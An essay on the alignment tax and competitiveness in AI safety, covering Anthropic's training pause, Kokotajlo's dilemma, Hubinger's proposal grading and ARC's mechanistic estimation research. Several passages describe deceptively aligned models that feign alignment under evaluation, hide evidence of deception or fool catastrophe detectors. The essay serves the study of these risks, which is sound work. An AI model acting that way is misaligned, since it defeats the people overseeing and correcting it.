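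The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause postpones them by two to three days, though the group thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic had delayed one training run while its other research continued. The episode shows that a leading company will accept some delay on its own, but it is weak evidence that companies will accept a large alignment tax without an agreement.

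Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and this promise may matter more. Lifland estimated that, if kept up, the practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates aren't independent. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

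Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time people need. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow down and coordinate with China on safety. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

A company can want everyone to slow down and still have a reason not to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this with made-up odds. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well when it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

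A voluntary agreement between companies to slow down could also be legally risky, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A law requiring every company in a country to slow down would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't bind competitors abroad.

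## How later research used and loosened the competitiveness requirement

Without an agreement to slow down, aligned systems have to keep up with unaligned ones. Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019) argues that they may manage this only if developers first build something dangerous. Prosaic AI alignment means aligning AI built with methods like today's, without assuming new insights into intelligence. Kokotajlo conjectured that the best AI would come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives in the best environments or datasets, and that a system lacking any of these would be much less competitive.

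Suppose the best route to general intelligence is to evolve huge neural networks in a varied collection of video games, and a researcher wants an AI that debates important questions in front of human judges. If she trains it from scratch to win debates, it lacks the training the games provide and will probably be much worse at finding the truth. If she instead retrains an AI from the games to debate, she starts with a far more capable system, but one whose goals nobody chose. Kokotajlo thought this was likely to produce a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training in order to keep its own aims. The retraining would have to change those aims, which is hard to do.

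### Training an agent and a question-answerer together

One reply, probably by Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, accepted the concern but argued that language would probably be enough. Text contains a lot of high-level thinking. It doesn't teach fine motor control, but that may not matter if the first advanced system's main job is to help build the next one. In that case, training from scratch on language might be competitive.

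Christiano almost certainly wrote the next reply. He doubted that predicting text and human demonstrations would be competitive, but he didn't think amplification had to rely on it. He imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update affecting both, so that the question-answerer always "knows everything the agent knows". The people overseeing a game-playing agent could then ask about its plans throughout training and use the answers to decide what to reward. A question-answerer added afterwards couldn't draw on everything the agent had learned from the main task, so its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's actions and a poor basis for judging them.

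Kokotajlo asked whether this was competitive. Would AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, have been nearly as good if it had also been learning to answer questions? Christiano's answer rested on two empirical premises:

- A network that plays StarCraft and answers questions needs to be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He considered this reasonably likely, because the network only has to report what it already knows, and he called it a key premise for the whole project.
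- Joint training can find such a network with only slightly more training time. He thought the answer was probably yes.

Kokotajlo was pleased that people could test the premises before it was too late. But both premises are about competitiveness. Even if they hold, a network could still give false answers wherever the judges can't check, so joint training still needs good oversight.

The commenter John_Maxwell questioned whether the leading systems would be agents. Kokotajlo then softened his post, writing that the dilemma doesn't really arise if learning text prediction reliably produces something that isn't an agent. In a later update, he wrote that pretrained language models probably aren't agentic or aware of their situation, and that he had doubted this too much.

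That concession covers pretrained models but doesn't mention the agents developers now build from them with reinforcement learning. Those agents look more like the ones Kokotajlo feared. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that current systems are already fully aware that people are evaluating them. If one drifted into ambitious long-term goals, it would do whatever made it look aligned, and further training might make it smarter without correcting the goals. A pretrained model may be a safer starting point than Kokotajlo expected in 2019, but the training that makes it a competitive agent could still produce the kind of agent he feared.

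### Grading whole proposals

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made competitiveness half of a marking scheme. He asked four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued its training objective, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without throwing away the whole lead?
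- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for?

The training criterion is much looser than Christiano's sublinear test. A lab with a six-month lead could spend five months on safety and still pass, even if the next model needed another five months. The criterion accounts for delay, which Christiano's test does not, but it assumes that a careful lab has a lead.

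One of the 11 proposals is a version of iterated amplification in which developers train the model to imitate a person who answers questions with its help. Whenever the target of the imitation changes, a person assisted by an earlier version of the model inspects the new version for signs of deception.

To assess outer alignment, Hubinger considered the result of unlimited training, which is in effect an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The tree's alignment depends on who the people are and how they behave, but he hoped it could be safe because developers can control what they do.

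Inner alignment depends on catching deception as soon as it appears, since a deceptive model may start hiding the evidence. The inspector is always at least as strong as the system that the model learned to imitate, but the model may become stronger than that system if it finds a more compact way to do the same work. This would weaken the proposal's main safety guarantee, because the inspector might then be weaker than the model, but Hubinger thought the proposal needed this improvement to be competitive in training.

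He expected training by imitation of human language to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control. The proposal would also fail if models hardly ever passed the inspection. Its performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some problems take a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the finished system can't solve them.

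These grades are qualitative. They mostly state what would have to be true for a proposal to work, so it is easy to see where each of the 11 proposals could fail but hard to rank them.

Carlsmith also treats competitiveness as a matter of degree. On his definition, people have solved the alignment problem if they avoid the bad forms of AI takeover without a "major loss" of access to the benefits of superintelligent AI, and can get a significant portion of those benefits from superintelligent agents. A somewhat slower or more expensive system could therefore meet this definition. He notes that people currently avoid the problem by not building such agents, and that whether they can continue to do so is a further question. Competition matters a great deal for that question, even on his more lenient definition.

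### What alignment training has cost so far

Early measurements suggested that the alignment tax might be small. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic prompted language models to behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants and found that the prompting didn't compromise the performance of large models.

The alignment tax can even be negative. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, and customers will pay for that, so companies have a commercial reason to do this kind of alignment work. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but mixing in ordinary pretraining data greatly reduced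 these drops.

Results for reasoning models have been less encouraging. Huang and colleagues, in *Safety Tax* (2025), took models that had already learned to reason step by step and trained them to respond safely to harmful requests. This made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, direct refusals improved safety more than training on reasoned responses, but it also harmed reasoning more.

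These experiments measure what developers give up for better behaviour in cases that people can judge, so they don't show what developers would give up to use a method that keeps working on superhuman systems. Such a method may not exist yet. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over, so competitiveness is still part of how he defines success.

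### Estimating catastrophes too rare to find by testing

Christiano's preferred backup is the research programme of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded and returned to in 2026 as executive director. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector that classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having a group of AI systems investigate the output. They then use the detector for adversarial training, focusing on the kinds of input that make a catastrophe most likely.

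The scheme has two big weaknesses. A model that is smarter than the detector might fool it. Developers also need to know how often catastrophes happen, and random testing is extremely slow when they are rare. Most of the center's recent work is on the second problem.

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, so someone testing random inputs would need roughly 10^18 of them to estimate it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples in total.

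The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. A model that was planning a catastrophe could easily make them occur together. For this reason, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, wants to break a model down into pieces that can't "conspire". In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), he points out that inspecting neurons one at a time isn't enough, because deception lies in how the parts interact.

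An algorithm would use these structures to calculate how often the network does something catastrophic. The center doesn't expect people to understand them, because an explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

### The matching sampling principle

The center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random testing at equal cost. For any network there should be an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator meet two bounds for every error tolerance ε:

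- Time: it takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
- Error: its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.

The estimator's limits on time and error match those of running 1/ε² random tests and averaging the results. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take roughly as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. The center also requires the estimator to answer questions about randomly chosen contexts, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

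The intuition is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary inputs, and a rough calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Perhaps its parts share inputs in a way the calculation didn't account for, in which case the explanation can describe the sharing. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Once the explanation has identified those ten inputs, the estimator can check every combination.

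Matching random sampling wouldn't be enough to find a catastrophe with a one in 10^18 chance. The whole safety application therefore depends on a separate hope, that an estimator which never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks. The center expects this because trained networks contain so much structure.

The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word the center has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must deduce a network's behaviour from its structure and never assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Someone relying on random samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer about 0.0001, because it has checked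 only 100 of the million inputs and would need an explanation of the pattern before extending it to the rest. Researchers can work with this idea, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle until someone formally defines "mechanistic".

### Accepting a tax of 100%

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so the Alignment Research Center has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as training proceeds. This algorithm may take as long as the training, up to a constant factor. The center describes equal time as an alignment tax of 100% and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

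That fails the 2017 sublinear test because the cost grows in proportion to training. If the careful developer from the earlier example spends half its resources on explanations each year before doubling the rest, it never grows, while its rival becomes about a million times larger in twenty years. This example exaggerates the problem, because companies also spend money on things other than training. Winer expects developers to use the mechanistic tools to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy that network, so the tax might not apply every time users run it.

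The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept a weaker version of the requirement. A reply under *Returning to ARC*, written on the center's behalf, says that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. A method's cost may therefore grow in proportion to the cost of training, but no faster. Christiano had already moved towards a bounded cost of this kind by 2021. A 100% tax could be quite acceptable under an agreement or law that applied to everyone, but in an open race developers would still face the coordination problem that Christiano had hoped to make easy.

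### What the center has shown

The strongest published result is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and random inputs. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, the averages of the neurons' activity, how they vary together, and more complicated statistical relationships, without ever running the network on an input. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error tolerance, the algorithm can match the accuracy of sampling and run faster by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output.

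They tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide with the more common ReLU activation function. With two hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, it did so by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. For probabilities that small, guessing zero would be more accurate than estimating from that many samples.

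Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. The method is further behind in actual running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

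Trained networks remain the main obstacle. The algorithm works because complicated relationships between neurons have little effect in a wide random network, but training can make some of those relationships very important. In 2025 the center reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained, but it hasn't fully solved that case. According to the same reply under Christiano's post, the center can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

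### Why the center wants to watch training

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The center plans for this worst case by observing training and recording each new structure as it appears.

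Winer expects this to help with knowledge that people don't have. Suppose a model learns that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. The explanation would come to include the same fact during training, so the estimated risk would rise if the model planned to use the chemical, even if no human knew about the danger. An outsider with only the finished weights couldn't build the explanation during training, so the method needs the developer's cooperation from the start.

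Several other parts of the plan are still missing. The center has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to ChatGPT. It also needs a mathematical description of what the AI should be aligned to, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that any such description exists, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person and the situation as well as on the model. The center also hopes to deal with a detector that a model can fool, in part by detecting when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't say how it would do this.

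Christiano thinks the programme depends on two claims. He considers it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and the method's overhead depends on this second claim. He estimates a 10% chance that the center achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
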